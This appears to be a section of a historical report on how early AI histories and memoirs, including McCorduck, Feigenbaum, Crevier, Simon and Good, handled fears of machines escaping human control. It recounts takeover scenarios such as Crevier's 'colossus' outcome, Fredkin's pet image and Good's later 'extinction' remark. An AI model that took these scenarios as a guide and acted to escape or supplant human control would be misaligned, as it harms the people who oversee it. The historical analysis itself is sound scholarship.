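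Public alarm appears most clearly in the summary of chapter 10, on robots. According to McCorduck, Shakey rolled into "the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to "some scurrilous publicity". She almost certainly means the *Life* article of 1970. The article did exaggerate, and Minsky disowned what it quoted him as saying. Much of the robot's fearsomeness came from the article's prose. But "scurrilous" is a judgment on the reporting, and the quality of the reporting has no bearing on the argument that a country cannot switch off a computer on which its economy depends.

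Part V, "The Tensions of Choice", is the main evidence against the common view of the book as legends of brass heads followed by confident science. It fills the last 54 pages, about 15 percent of the book. McCorduck opens chapter 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", by asking whether people can create artificial intelligence and whether, if they can, they should. She then reviews Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* and the responses to it. The chapter is 24 pages long, nearly as long as the one on legends.

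"Should it?" could include the danger that people might lose control of what they make. Choosing to discuss Weizenbaum narrowed the question, since his objection holds even for machines that work perfectly. McCorduck had seen the program that set off his concern. By McCorduck's account, in 1965 she watched Andrei Yershov, a visiting Soviet computer scientist, use a version of ELIZA called Doctor. He knew that it was a program, but within a few exchanges he was confiding his worries about his wife and children. She found it uncanny and thought about it for the rest of her life, but adds, "I never thought it was wicked." She was ready to discuss whether such a machine was wicked, but the question of whether anybody could stop it did not arise, because people could simply stop using it.

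In chapter 14, "Forging the Gods", McCorduck appraises what she calls the central scientific claim of AI, that a physical system can embody symbols. She suggests that this claim may do for the study of mind what the theory of evolution did for biology, and she describes AI as a bridge between science and art. She says that she "speculates as to future directions" only when she reaches the end of the summary. The chapter's title is much bolder, and it suits both of her traditions because Homer's divine smith makes his helpers in a forge and the Bible forbids forging gods.

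No summary mentions takeover, control or an intelligence explosion. None names Wiener as a critic, and none mentions Good or Michie. These omissions are weak evidence about the book's contents, because the summaries also leave out Minsky and McCarthy, who are central figures in it. The opponents McCorduck thought worth highlighting in the summaries are Taube, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. Taube and Dreyfus denied that machine intelligence was possible, and Weizenbaum thought much of the work on it was morally wrong.

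### The Hellenic and the Hebraic

To organise all these reactions, McCorduck used her Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes, which in her view have existed side by side since antiquity.

McCorduck's leading Hellenic example is Hephaestus, the lame smith of the Greek gods. In the *Iliad* he has made human-like attendants who help him at his forge, and golden tripods that serve food and wine at banquets. She later added the ships of the *Odyssey*, after a classical scholar told her that something had to be steering them. The gods don't object to these machines, which she described on the Lex Fridman Podcast as "party help". McCorduck writes that the Second Commandment, which forbids making graven images, was being written down at about the same time as poets were telling these stories. She derives the Hebraic attitude from this commandment and traces it through the golem of Prague, Frankenstein's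 monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

The scheme is useful as an account of moods because it explains why people who know nothing about computers can react to the idea of a thinking machine with instant delight or disgust, and why these reactions are so hard to change with technical facts. McCorduck met both reactions. In *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of her 2019 memoir, she recalls fellow humanists who saw her curiosity about computers as "selling out to the machines", which she calls "fearful nonsense".

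McCorduck's label "Hebraic" works much less well on predictions. Wiener claimed that a machine trained on war games might win the war by the rules of the game and sacrifice the country. Whether this is true depends on how such machines learn and what their programmers ask of them, not on Wiener's temperament. But a reader who files the claim under "Hebraic" is likely to discuss the temperament or religious background of the person making it, and to reply that building machines is no sin. McCorduck came close to giving that reply on the Lex Fridman Podcast. To people who say that there will be downsides, she answered, "yes, there are. But blasphemy is not one of them." She is right about blasphemy, but that does not remove the downsides.

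The scheme also reduces optimism to temperament. Welcoming thinking machines because one likes company is no better reasoned than dreading them because one is easily frightened. McCorduck did apply the label to her own side, but as a compliment. In *The Future*, a memoir excerpt published by the Computer History Museum, McCorduck (2020) placed the early researchers "firmly in the Hellenistic tradition" and included herself. If calling a warning "Hebraic" is a reason to look for hidden motives behind it, calling a promise "Hellenic" should be too.

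McCorduck's scheme has no place for a person who builds thinking machines and also worries about them, because it uses a single scale, from wanting the machines to rejecting them. It needs a second scale for whether people expect to control them. Samuel wanted the machines and expected no trouble. Weizenbaum rejected some of them even assuming they would obey. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, but in the same paper he made everything conditional on its being docile. By McCorduck's definitions he is a Hellenist for the first opinion and has no label for the second. The same goes for Minsky, who ran a laboratory devoted to building intelligent machines and told a journalist that we might end up as their pets.

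This gap matters because it leaves out the group whose fears are most informative. A theologian who condemns thinking machines and a salesman who praises them may both know very little about how the machines work. A researcher who has spent twenty years trying to build one, and wants to succeed, has no obvious motive for inventing doubts about whether people will be able to control it.

McCorduck's examples also fit the scheme poorly. In the legend, a rabbi made the golem of Prague to defend the community, and McCorduck's own list describes him as a spy on the city's gentiles. He was therefore a helper, much like the attendants of Hephaestus. Lucian told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice in Greek in the second century, some sixteen hundred years before Goethe turned it into a poem. Hephaestus made banquet furniture, but in Hesiod he also moulds Pandora out of earth and water, on the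 orders of Zeus, as a punishment for mankind. The Greeks, who had no commandment against images, still told stories about artificial beings that ruined the people who accepted them.

*Frankenstein* is the most interesting case because McCorduck read the novel so well. On the podcast she pointed out that the creature wants love and becomes a monster only after its maker runs away from it. On that reading, Victor's sin, if he committed one, was abandoning the creature. In *The Future* she quotes the dying Victor urging a terrified ship's crew to press on through the ice, and mentions that she kept a phrase from the speech framed above her desk. The novel is probably not about sacrilege, since it can serve both as the model of Hebraic dread and as a motto for explorers.

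One could fairly defend McCorduck by saying that the two names are only labels, and that not every Greek story has to be optimistic. But without the religious ancestry, the stories in the Hebraic group are united by somebody making a helper and being unable to manage it. That is an engineering problem, which people of any temperament can work on.

McCarthy had a rival explanation, which he put to McCorduck several times and called the "literary problem". Stories need a hero and a villain, and because the hero is usually human, a machine tends to be the villain. McCorduck thought he was right, and about stories he probably was. This is a decent reason to discount a fear that somebody picked up from *R.U.R.*, but none of the serious warnings of the 1960s had a villain, including Wiener's, in which the machine ruins its owners by obeying them.

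### Fredkin, and what the founders expected

Fredkin is the clearest example of a researcher who told McCorduck that machines would outgrow people. He forecast that bored AIs might keep us as pets. She dates the remark to more than forty years before her memoir, which puts it in the period of her interviews.

In this report's terms, this is mainly a fear of being surpassed, if it is a fear. Fredkin imagined machines with better things to think about than people, not machines with a grudge or a plan for conquest. But a pet does not decide where the household lives or what it eats. Anybody who takes the image seriously has to accept that people would lose control, and that this could happen without a struggle and perhaps in comfort. The joke makes this easy to miss. It also leaves out the worst possibility, which is that machines bored with people might get rid of them, as some owners do with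 their pets.

In the memoir, McCorduck goes straight from Fredkin's forecast about real machines to Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which bored AIs leave their human companions behind. She then turns to philosophers who have treated the matter seriously. But she first responds with fiction, as the common view says these histories do, even though Fredkin's forecast did not come from fiction.

Other pioneers shared Fredkin's expectation that machines would surpass humans. McCorduck writes that Newell and Simon wanted to model how people prove theorems, not to build a machine that would out-think everyone, but that "each of them conceded that inevitable outcome". Minsky had written in 1966 that machines were unlikely to stop just short of human intelligence, in a passage that Clarke later quoted in *Playboy*. In *The Future*, McCorduck writes that the pioneers in general expected from the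 beginning that machines would eventually be smarter than humans, and "saw this as a great benefit".

So several founders agreed with the most alarming writing about AI that machines would surpass people, but they did not mind. They thought, as McCorduck did, that more intelligence is like more virtue, and nobody can have too much virtue.

The argument then depends on comparing intelligence with virtue, and the comparison is weak. More honesty makes someone a better person whatever he is trying to do, but more intelligence only makes him better at doing it, whether he is a doctor or a poisoner. McCorduck reports a standard account in which an intelligent agent has goals, forms beliefs and plans the actions that will best reach its goals, but nothing in that account makes the goals good. Good had seen this difficulty in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines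 the aim of serving human beings. The founders may have assumed that their machines would have decent aims because they themselves were decent people. Wiener would have replied that decent people often fail to say what they want.

Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher on pattern recognition, offered a different kind of reassurance. When he and McCorduck discussed machines as substitutes for humans, he asked, "Will the machine substitute me for myself?" and answered, "Of course not." McCorduck quotes this with approval in *The Male Gaze*. It is a good reply to the fear that a machine could take over one's identity, but it doesn't address whether a machine could take someone's job or whether humans would control the machines.

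McCorduck's own position in the 1970s is hard to determine. In the memoir she says she was agnostic about the scientific importance of the work, but also that she and the researchers were certain AI would come at some distant date and that its arrival would be excellent. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that even when she finished the book she did not know whether the researchers would succeed, and that the final chapter was "very wishy washy, frankly". Perhaps she believed in AI in the long run but doubted these particular people and their methods. Either way, she was unsure whether they would succeed, so it was natural for her to spend the last chapter on that question rather than on how to live with the machine.

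### The 2004 edition and its reviewers

*Machines Who Think* stayed in print for nearly twenty years and was translated into many languages, according to the publisher's description that dusan (2016) posted in *Pamela McCorduck* on the Monoskop site. Simon urged McCorduck to bring the book back into print. A few months before he died, he wrote to her that more machines were thinking every day and that he expected every one of them to want a copy.

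The new edition appeared in 2004 with a foreword, two timelines and the long afterword, but McCorduck left the original text unchanged. Richard Ennals reviewed it in *AI & Society* under the title *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004) (A K Peters was the publisher). He called it brave to reprint a scientific book unchanged after 25 years, especially in a field with so many hopes and disappointments. The decision was also lucky for historians, because it kept what McCorduck wrote about fear in 1979 free of revisions made in the light of later events.

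The afterword begins with the boom of the late 1970s and early 1980s, when AI became what McCorduck calls "a celebrity science". She also describes meeting intelligent robots at a conference in the summer of 2003. Some readers thought she was too hard on the robots, and in reply she pointed to a race for driverless vehicles that the American military's research agency held in the desert in March 2004. The best vehicle stopped after a little over seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course (McCorduck wrote 30). She thought important AI would come, "but not in a rush".

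She took the danger more seriously than that might suggest. On the web page that accompanied the edition, McCorduck brings up Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had called for a halt to AI and some other research. She notes that he was far from the first to worry, and that the usual argument against a halt is that the benefits will outweigh the dangers. She adds that "nobody believes that there's no chance of danger". Samuel had seen no threat, and about half of Michie's respondents only a negligible one, so her statement marked a change in what a friend of the field would say in public.

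Her case for going ahead is less impressive than her admission of the danger. She supports it with robots that help old people stay in their homes, tiny sensors that watch for terrorists at the Super Bowl, and programs that can tell a natural outbreak of disease from an attack. These are good uses, and some would save lives, but they are all narrow systems. The danger she had granted comes from machines smart enough to take our place, and a society could have the narrow systems without building those machines. To justify the larger risk, she would have needed benefits that only the more powerful machines can bring.

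McCorduck also argues that people have no choice about building intelligent machines, although in 1979 she had called this part of her subject "The Tensions of Choice". "I don't think we can say no," she writes, explaining that such machines belong with libraries and encyclopedias in a long human effort to educate ourselves. Chapter 1 makes a similar argument, using the brazen heads as its example instead of the Web. A long-standing impulse may well be hard to resist, though people do restrain some very old ones. But if she was right that nobody can refuse to build a dangerous machine, people have all the more need to know how to control it.

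The review excerpts that McCorduck chose for her web page are favorable and mostly discuss subjects other than danger. *Nature* recommended the book for its story of how the pioneers went about their problem, and *Scientific American* found that the "enormous, if stealthy" influence of AI had borne out many of the wonders she foretold. Authors choose excerpts to attract readers, so the absence of danger from these two doesn't show whether the full reviews discussed it.

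The most useful of these reviews is from *AI Magazine*, whose reviewer credited McCorduck with establishing the sequence of events and the larger story that most later histories follow. McCorduck's page dates the review to the winter of 2004, but dusan lists it under 2003, with Philip Mirowski as the author, and the review describes the book as approaching its twenty-fifth year. It is therefore probably a review of the original edition. Mirowski also severely criticized what she had left out. If he was right about her influence, her decisions about where to put the fear affected later histories as well.

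An earlier critic had also noticed something missing. In 1984 the evangelical magazine Christianity Today compared McCorduck with Weizenbaum in *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?*. The reviewer found Weizenbaum's solutions unsatisfactory but credited him with raising crucial questions, "unlike Pamela McCorduck", whom he called AI's "head cheerleader" for the general public. He complained that she was too happy to see the old idea of man become obsolete and had not asked enough questions. McCorduck's scheme would lead us to expect the Hebraic attitude from a Christian magazine, but the complaint in this passage is not about graven images.

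That is unfair to McCorduck, who spent a chapter on whether anyone should create artificial intelligence at all. She subtitled the book "A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence", and she did treat those prospects as open to moral question. Judging by her own summaries and later retellings, the common view of *Machines Who Think* is half right. McCorduck traced the fear from the golem of Prague to the present, where she found it in hostile critics, in a sensational magazine and in Weizenbaum's conscience. People at the centre of the field also told her in good humour that machines would surpass us, and she reported it in the same spirit, but she seems not to have asked them how they proposed to stay in charge.

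## The Fifth Generation (1983) and AI: The Tumultuous History (1993)

Four years after *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum published *The Fifth Generation*, which was much more alarmed in tone. It warned Americans that intelligent machines were coming and that Japan intended to dominate the technology. Crevier published his history about ten years later, after the boom had collapsed. Its last chapter discussed what the machines themselves might do to people.

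### A threat from Tokyo

Feigenbaum had wanted for years to make AI bigger. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he told Nilsson that only a handful of people practised AI in the 1970s, and that they would never reach "the ultra-intelligent machine", or whatever grand vision they had, by working piecemeal. The term is almost exactly Good's, but Good had made everything depend on the machine being docile, while Feigenbaum used the term only to name a goal.

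Feigenbaum pursued expert systems. His group at Stanford had built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, and then removed its medical knowledge so that it could use other specialists' rules. He and his colleague Penny Nii tested the empty version by questioning a lung specialist over several visits, and within a month they had a good program for diagnosing lung disease. The group was soon mailing hundreds of tapes to people who wanted to build their own systems, and companies formed to sell the software.

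An expert system is a poor example of what Wiener had feared. A specialist states the rules, a programmer types them in, and anyone can read them. Samuel's assurance that a machine contains only what somebody put there fits an expert system much better than it fitted his own checkers program. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs and not about human-level machines. He knew of no survey between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005 that asked experts when human-level machines would arrive.

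Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) reported in *The fifth generation*, a magazine article adapted from their book, that the Japanese government had announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981 with about $450 million of seed money for ten years. The new computers were meant to converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. When the two visited the project's institute in Tokyo in August 1982, they found forty researchers at long tables with very few computers. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had insisted that everyone but himself be under thirty-five.

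Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, an essay on AI's booms and busts in the United States, sets out the case in the book's opening pages. It has three steps:

1. Computers are creating a new wealth of nations, in which information and knowledge matter more than material resources.
2. Japan has few natural resources, so it has no choice but to dominate the computer industry and build a knowledge industry.
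3. A national AI project is therefore Japan's bid to become the dominant industrial power, and if it succeeds the United States will become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

Feigenbaum and McCorduck concluded that Americans should start a large, concentrated project of their own, "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems, and that national defense required it.

The argument depends on two more assumptions: that the Japanese project would work and that one country's gain would be the other's ruin. John McCarthy doubted both. He reviewed the book for the April 1984 issue of *Reason*, as Haddad (1984) reported in *fifth generation*, a message to an early online discussion group. A draft from November 1983 survives in the archived computer files of the Stanford AI laboratory as SAILDART's *The Fifth Generation* (1983). McCarthy expected the Japanese to succeed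 with the hardware, but he thought some of their goals, such as common sense, required discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the institute and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He also disliked the "apocalyptic language" of Western computer scientists, who wrote as if only one country's computer industry could survive. In his notes at the end of the draft, he remarked that journalists like to hold readers' attention by threatening them with death.

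### Whose control?

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's article does consider the "dark thought" that AI technology might "slip away out of our control", with severe effects on industry, the standard of living and defense. By "our" they mean America's, and their fear is that competitors will gain control of the technology, which could happen even if the machines always obeyed people. Joseph Weizenbaum, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983, quoted a similar passage about letting the technology slip away "to the Japanese or to anyone else".

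*The Fifth Generation* made bold claims about how capable the machines would be. One passage, which the Alicia Patterson Foundation reproduces, says that machines were beginning to produce knowledge, often faster and better than "the humans who taught them". Another, which Weizenbaum quoted, says that the essence of the computer revolution is that the burden of producing the world's future knowledge would pass from human heads to machines. In the article, Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe the arrival of reasoning machines as a "singularity", an event so unprecedented that ordinary prediction fails. They quote *Fortune* on the significance of a nonhuman entity whose intelligence approaches or exceeds mankind's, and admit that they cannot imagine the full consequences either.

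From this they conclude that the United States should start at once. "We can decide when we shall participate, not if," they write. But if nobody can foresee what such machines will do to science, economics and war, some of the consequences may be very bad, and that uncertainty is at least as good a reason for care as for speed. They could reply that a country that holds back gets the consequences anyway, on a rival's terms. That is a serious reply, but it also makes it more important to know what the dangers are, and the article ends without naming any. It mentions "all the risks apparent" in a venture onto "sacred ground" and says that dark and menacing shadows must not keep us from the light. The phrase "sacred ground" fits the attitude McCorduck calls Hebraic, in which building minds is wrong because it is a trespass.

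The omission is most surprising in what Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote about war. By Weizenbaum's account, the chapter on defense in *The Fifth Generation* was six pages long and mostly praised the Pentagon's research agency. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were in awe of a recent battle in which the Israelis had shot down seventy-nine Syrian aircraft without a loss. They attributed the result largely to people's skilful management of electronic warfare, and predicted that computers would do the managing in future. They also looked forward to smart weapons with "zero probability of error".

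Wiener chose a military machine as his example in 1960 because speed and high stakes make correction hardest there. A weapon that follows its instructions perfectly offers no protection if those instructions don't match what the country wants. The article doesn't address this problem, and neither McCarthy nor Weizenbaum reports a passage in the book that does.

Weizenbaum did not himself raise the fear of machines beyond human control. He objected that the weapons would kill more people and that the friendly machines in *The Fifth Generation* would spare people the trouble of dealing with one another. He was particularly offended by a "geriatric robot" that would listen to old people's stories and never tire of them. McCorduck later explained that she had invented the robot to make college students laugh, and that she had put it back after the book's editor cut it. The joke had some basis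 in fact, because Japan did hope that AI would help look after its old people.

Weizenbaum came closest to the fear of losing control when he wrote of a Faustian bargain. He thought people might give up the right and responsibility to determine their own values in exchange for entertainment and convenience, much as parents were already leaving their children to the television. Wiener had a similar worry about the people he called gadget worshippers. Neither man's argument requires a very clever machine, and Weizenbaum did not expect one. McCorduck's memoir says that Weizenbaum, unlike the philosophers, thought AI could certainly succeed but must not be allowed to. Yet in his review of *The Fifth Generation*, he called the ambition to match the whole range of the human mind "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". Perhaps he had changed his mind since 1976, or perhaps he thought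 AI could succeed at enough tasks to do harm. Either way, the book's fiercest critic had no reason to ask Feigenbaum and McCorduck how they would control a superhuman machine.

### What the threat did for AI

Garvey argues that the threat from Japan replaced promises as a way to win funding for AI. In his account, Newell, Simon and the other pioneers won money from the American military's research agency by predicting great things within a decade or so. When these failed to appear, the agency cut its support. Hans Moravec, whom Crevier interviewed, described researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration", who felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than they had in the last. By the late 1970s nobody would give AI researchers much money for another promise, but Feigenbaum could still warn the same funders that Japan was about to get the machines first.

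Garvey's evidence for the effect is good. In an invited speech in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then went home and toured computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm. After the book came out, Congress invited him to testify, and the military's research agency began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Garvey describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar program. Britain and the European Community started their own programs. In the 2007 oral history, as Garvey quotes it, Feigenbaum said that the book had "a huge influence" on the American program and had got congressional staffs behind it.

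That testimony comes from a man who would enjoy having been influential, so it may overstate the book's role. Others were also frightened. Garvey himself cites a letter on the "challenge" of the Fifth Generation that the president of the main American computing society published in August 1982, and calls its tone hysterical. McCorduck recalls a Manhattan cocktail party in April 1983 at which Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, told her that the contest with Japan was a life-and-death struggle. The book had criticized IBM harshly for its hostility to AI, so Gomory had little reason to flatter its authors by agreeing. Washington might well have paid for a large computing program without Feigenbaum, though perhaps with less AI in it.

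Garvey goes further on Feigenbaum's motives. He presents the alarm as a plan to revive the field, and says the two authors did not intend to describe the Japanese project fairly. The contrast between the speech in Tokyo and the tour at home does look bad, but a person can both admire and fear a rival's project. Feigenbaum paid his own fares to give the warning, which may mean that he was worried or that he was an excellent salesman. He also had money at stake, since he had helped to found two companies that sold AI software. None of this settles whether he believed his own warning. A private letter discounting the danger would be strong evidence that he did not, but Garvey cites nothing of the kind.

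Garvey is also a little unfair to the book when he says that the Japanese project was no threat because it had no plans for commercial products. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted the project's planners, who had written that the work would give Japan "bargaining power". The book exaggerated an economic ambition that the planners did have.

Part of the trouble is the word "threat". Garvey treats threats and promises as near equivalents, since both commit the speaker to doing something. Feigenbaum, however, was warning about what other people would do, and a warning is true or false whatever the speaker hopes to gain by it. His warning also depended on the old promises, now with a Japanese date attached, because Japan would gain very little from expert systems that could not do what he said they could. Weizenbaum noticed this at the time, and pointed out that Newell and Simon had described machines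 that "think, that learn and that create" as already existing in 1958.

Some warnings about uncontrollable machines may also be a way of raising money, like the warnings about rivals that Garvey describes. But the two kinds of warning call for different responses. The natural response to a rival who is about to get a powerful technology is to hurry, which is dangerous if nobody knows how to control the technology, because it leaves less time to find out. Michie's group at Lake Como listed cut-throat international competition in AI among the risks in 1972, and eleven years later Feigenbaum and McCorduck offered that competition as the reason to build the technology.

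### Crevier's history, after the boom

By the time Crevier's book came out, the fear of Japan had faded. Japan's Fifth Generation project had not come to dominate world computing, and the country's economy was in trouble.

According to the publisher's description of Crevier's book, his interviewees also included Reddy and Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory after Minsky. Much of the story he told was about disappointment. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Crevier wrote that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier. Older researchers had learned to guard against exaggeration, and some of them cautioned their younger colleagues when the boom came.

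Muehlhauser also quotes Crevier on the 1970 *Life* article. Crevier reported that Minsky had denounced it in a letter, and added that Shakey, which Darrach had imagined exploring the moon for months, "could barely negotiate straight corridors!" These corrections are useful, but they make the episode a lesson about hype and have no bearing on what the article said about control.

Crevier himself considers AI's possible dangers as well as its benefits in his final chapter, according to *The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, Perry's (2009) review for the magazine *Cryonics*. Perry reports that the chapter sets out three main outcomes, two of them bad.

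In the "colossus" scenario, advanced AIs take over the planet. People become completely dependent on them, "like lab animals", or the AIs eliminate them. This is much grimmer than Fredkin's pets. The name probably comes from D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, although it was also the name of a British wartime code-breaking machine. *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023) describes the plot, in which a scientist called Charles Forbin builds a supercomputer to protect the United States from foreign enemies. He makes it impregnable so that no enemy can disable it, then finds that nobody else can disable it either.

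The name is fictional, but working scientists had already described the problem in the story. Wiener had discussed handing nuclear decisions to a machine six years before the novel appeared, and in the year of the film, the article in *Life* reported Minsky as explaining why a nation could not risk unplugging its defense computer. In 1993 a historian could hardly have found a better-known short name for this worry. However, readers who recognise the film may take the scenario for a film plot, and nothing in Perry's summary connects it with Wiener, Good or Minsky.

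In the "big brother" scenario, named after the ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, AIs severely compromise privacy and restrict people's choices about how to live. In Orwell's novel, human beings do the watching on behalf of a party. Perry does not say whether Crevier's AIs would be working for a government or for themselves. If they are working for themselves, this is a milder version of the takeover. AIs working for a government, however, may be under perfect control, and better methods of controlling machines would then only help the people who own them.

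In the third outcome, labeled "blissful", the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and people may become immortal and godlike through brain implants or uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer). Moravec had argued for uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Uploading addresses the fear of being surpassed by letting people keep up with the machines. It helps less with the fear of losing control, because somebody has to manage the machines safely until uploading is developed.

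Crevier had some personal interest in the pleasant version. Perry mentions that Crevier and Minsky were both members of Alcor, an organisation that preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology can revive them. This may have inclined Crevier to optimism, but anyone who expects to be revived in the distant future also has an unusually strong reason to care who controls it.

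Crevier declined to say which outcome was likely, and he allowed for a fourth, in which AI never delivers what people expect of it. Perry thought that Crevier clearly sympathized with the optimists and expected enormous benefits if people handled the technology correctly. That condition is about as vague as Good's "docile enough", and Perry reports no proposal for meeting it and no account of how a takeover would begin. Crevier was honest not to choose, given how badly earlier forecasts had turned out. But a list of possible futures without odds or causes does not tell the reader whether he considered a takeover nearly as likely as bliss or extremely remote.

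The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought instead that Crevier had played down the dislocating effect of meeting an intelligence greater than our own, and compared the book to a sermon for believers. The two reviews are compatible, since a writer can include the end of humanity among his scenarios and still leave readers feeling cheerful, especially if most of the book is about something else. Even so, Crevier's discussion of a takeover counts against the common view because it comes at the end of the book, as something real machines might do, rather than in an opening chapter on legend.

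According to the same reviewer, Crevier predicted that by 2020 or so computers would be able to reason at the level of common sense, which every thinking machine had so far lacked. That forecast placed these scenarios within readers' own lifetimes. The publisher's description is more cautious, saying only that researchers hoped to teach computers common sense early in the next century. McCarthy, who had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, did not commit to a date. Muehlhauser found that in 1977 McCarthy had said AI would take between five and 500 years and needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

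Crevier's forecast was only slightly too early, which is impressive for one made some thirty years ahead, in the middle of an AI winter. McCorduck's memoir cites a 2017 index of AI progress, which found that programs able to beat the best human players at a game still faltered if anyone altered the task even slightly. That fairly describes a machine without common sense. Chatbots that could deal sensibly with everyday situations nobody had prepared them for reached the public at the end of 2022, and their successors are far better at it.

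However, the machines' builders got there by training them on huge quantities of text, rather than by Feigenbaum's route of typing in rules that specialists had stated. Nobody can read through such a program's knowledge as a doctor could with MYCIN's. Samuel's assurance that a machine contains only what its programmer put there is much less comforting when the programmer does not know what it contains.

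## Memoirs and autobiographical notes

A memoir can show that its author later changed his mind, or had a doubt at the time and kept it to himself, whereas a history records what its author thought at publication. Researchers in mid-career have laboratories to fund and colleagues to get along with, so a fear they never mentioned to an interviewer in the 1970s may appear in something they wrote at eighty.

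Memoirs are unreliable where people remember their lives as more consistent than they were. In *Models of My Life*, Simon (1991) admits this mistake. He had imagined that he always wanted a career in research, but the documents did not support this, and as late as 1942 he was considering the civil service and even politics. McCorduck is partly protected against hindsight because she quotes dated entries from her journal. In November 1974 she wrote that she had once taken offence at the idea of computers writing novels, but would now welcome a new form of intelligence living in parallel with people. The entry is good evidence of what she thought in 1974, though she chose in 2019 which entries to print.

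### Simon's maze without a monster

In *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (Turkle, 1991), a review of Simon's autobiography, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle complained that he "barely acknowledges" four decades of controversy over AI and dismisses most of it as romantic resistance. In an interview printed with the review, Simon said he had begun to reminisce when McCorduck questioned him for *Machines Who Think*.

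Simon wrote that electronic computers had definitively answered the old question of how a physical system can have thoughts, because computers are physical systems and they think. He did not believe that people lost anything by this. He found it "beautiful, not demeaning" to show that complicated behaviour comes from very simple components, and he suspected his opponents of wanting to keep a deep mystery at the core of man.

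This is a reasonable answer to hurt pride, which is part of the fear of being surpassed. It doesn't help someone who accepts that machines can think and wonders who will control them.

In "On Being Argumentative", the chapter about his quarrels, Simon writes that the most contentious issue of all is whether one should speak of computers as thinking. He compares his position to Darwin's and Galileo's, since all three had to argue against something that most readers already "knew". He and Newell seldom answered critics directly, preferring to build a program that did what the critic had said no program could do. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser asserted in 1963 that computers could not respond to emotions or have several goals at once, Simon took it as a challenge and in 1967 published a model of how motives and emotions control thinking.

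Building an intelligent machine is the best reply to people who say it can't be done, but it makes people who fear such a machine more afraid. A machine with several goals and something like motives is closer to what Good had in mind when he wrote in 1970 that people must watch the motivation of the machines.

Simon left room for the question of control in a letter to his daughter Barbara, written in May 1977 and reprinted in his autobiography. She had asked him about Weizenbaum, whose *Computer Power and Human Reason* had come out the year before. He told her the story was complicated and divided it into what AI had achieved and would achieve, what this meant for society, and how people felt about intelligent machines. He thought the first two were matters of fact and only the feelings were beyond demonstration and proof.

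Whether people can stop a machine they have built is a matter of fact, so Simon's scheme treats the fear of losing control more fairly than McCorduck's Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes do. But Simon added that the answers about society depend partly on how much AI achieves, which encourages people to wait and see. Waiting is sensible when mistakes can be corrected afterwards, and Wiener doubted that they could be with fast machines.

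The autobiography also contains Simon's one attempt at fiction, "The Apple", which he wrote in the 1950s to illustrate his theory of decisions. Hugo lives alone in a castle with innumerable rooms, whose doors lock behind him as he goes through. Now and then he finds a meal on a table. He gradually develops a taste for white bread and ripe olives, and has to search longer for meals that include them. Simon meant Hugo to stand for anybody who chooses with limited knowledge, and the story is not about machines. But a reader worried about losing control of machines would notice the line saying that Hugo had never asked his mother who put the food on the tables.

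Simon called such a life a maze without a Minotaur. Turkle suggested that his kind of rationalism might blind people to the Minotaurs in their own mazes, by which she meant memory, fantasy and passion, the things she thought his account of the mind left out. Although she was a critic of AI reviewing one of its founders, she too wrote nothing about machines getting out of control. In a friendlier review that shares the book's title, *Models of My Life*, Gladwin quotes Simon's remark that he had made very few wrenching decisions and had mostly responded to opportunities in obvious ways. If he came to AI that way, he may never have stopped to ask whether anybody should build thinking machines.

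Simon was alert to the danger of power in human hands. His only reservation about making Richard Cyert dean of his school was that Cyert seemed to enjoy power too much. After a long, frank talk with him, Simon was persuaded that Cyert also cared about the school's goals. This was very nearly what Good advised doing with machines. It worked with Cyert because Simon could judge his character and because the university could always have replaced him.

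Simon went further in a conversation that McCorduck recalls from some forty years before her memoir. He asked her whether she would agree to let human values be perpetuated by "beasties" that carried them on flawlessly. The question implies that people might no longer be around to do it themselves. Simon expected her to say no and was surprised when she didn't. McCorduck writes that they never discussed which values they meant. So at least one founder thought about machines as successors to humanity and could raise the subject calmly with a friend. The word "flawlessly" removes the main difficulty, since the people who feared such machines doubted that anyone could pass on human values without mistakes.

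In 1991 Simon still stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and said that only the time frame had been a bit short. A computer beat the champion in 1997. Simon was right about what machines would be able to do, so his lack of interest in controlling them is harder to excuse as a realistic response to weak programs.

### Good's correction

I. J. Good's change of mind is the clearest case of private doubt. He opened his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine by declaring that man's survival depended on building one early. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. Good wrote a playful one in the third person. In it he quoted the paper's opening sentence, noted that those were his words during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival'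 should be replaced by 'extinction.'"

Good goes on to explain in the note that he thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition. Writing about himself in the third person, he said, "He thinks we are lemmings."

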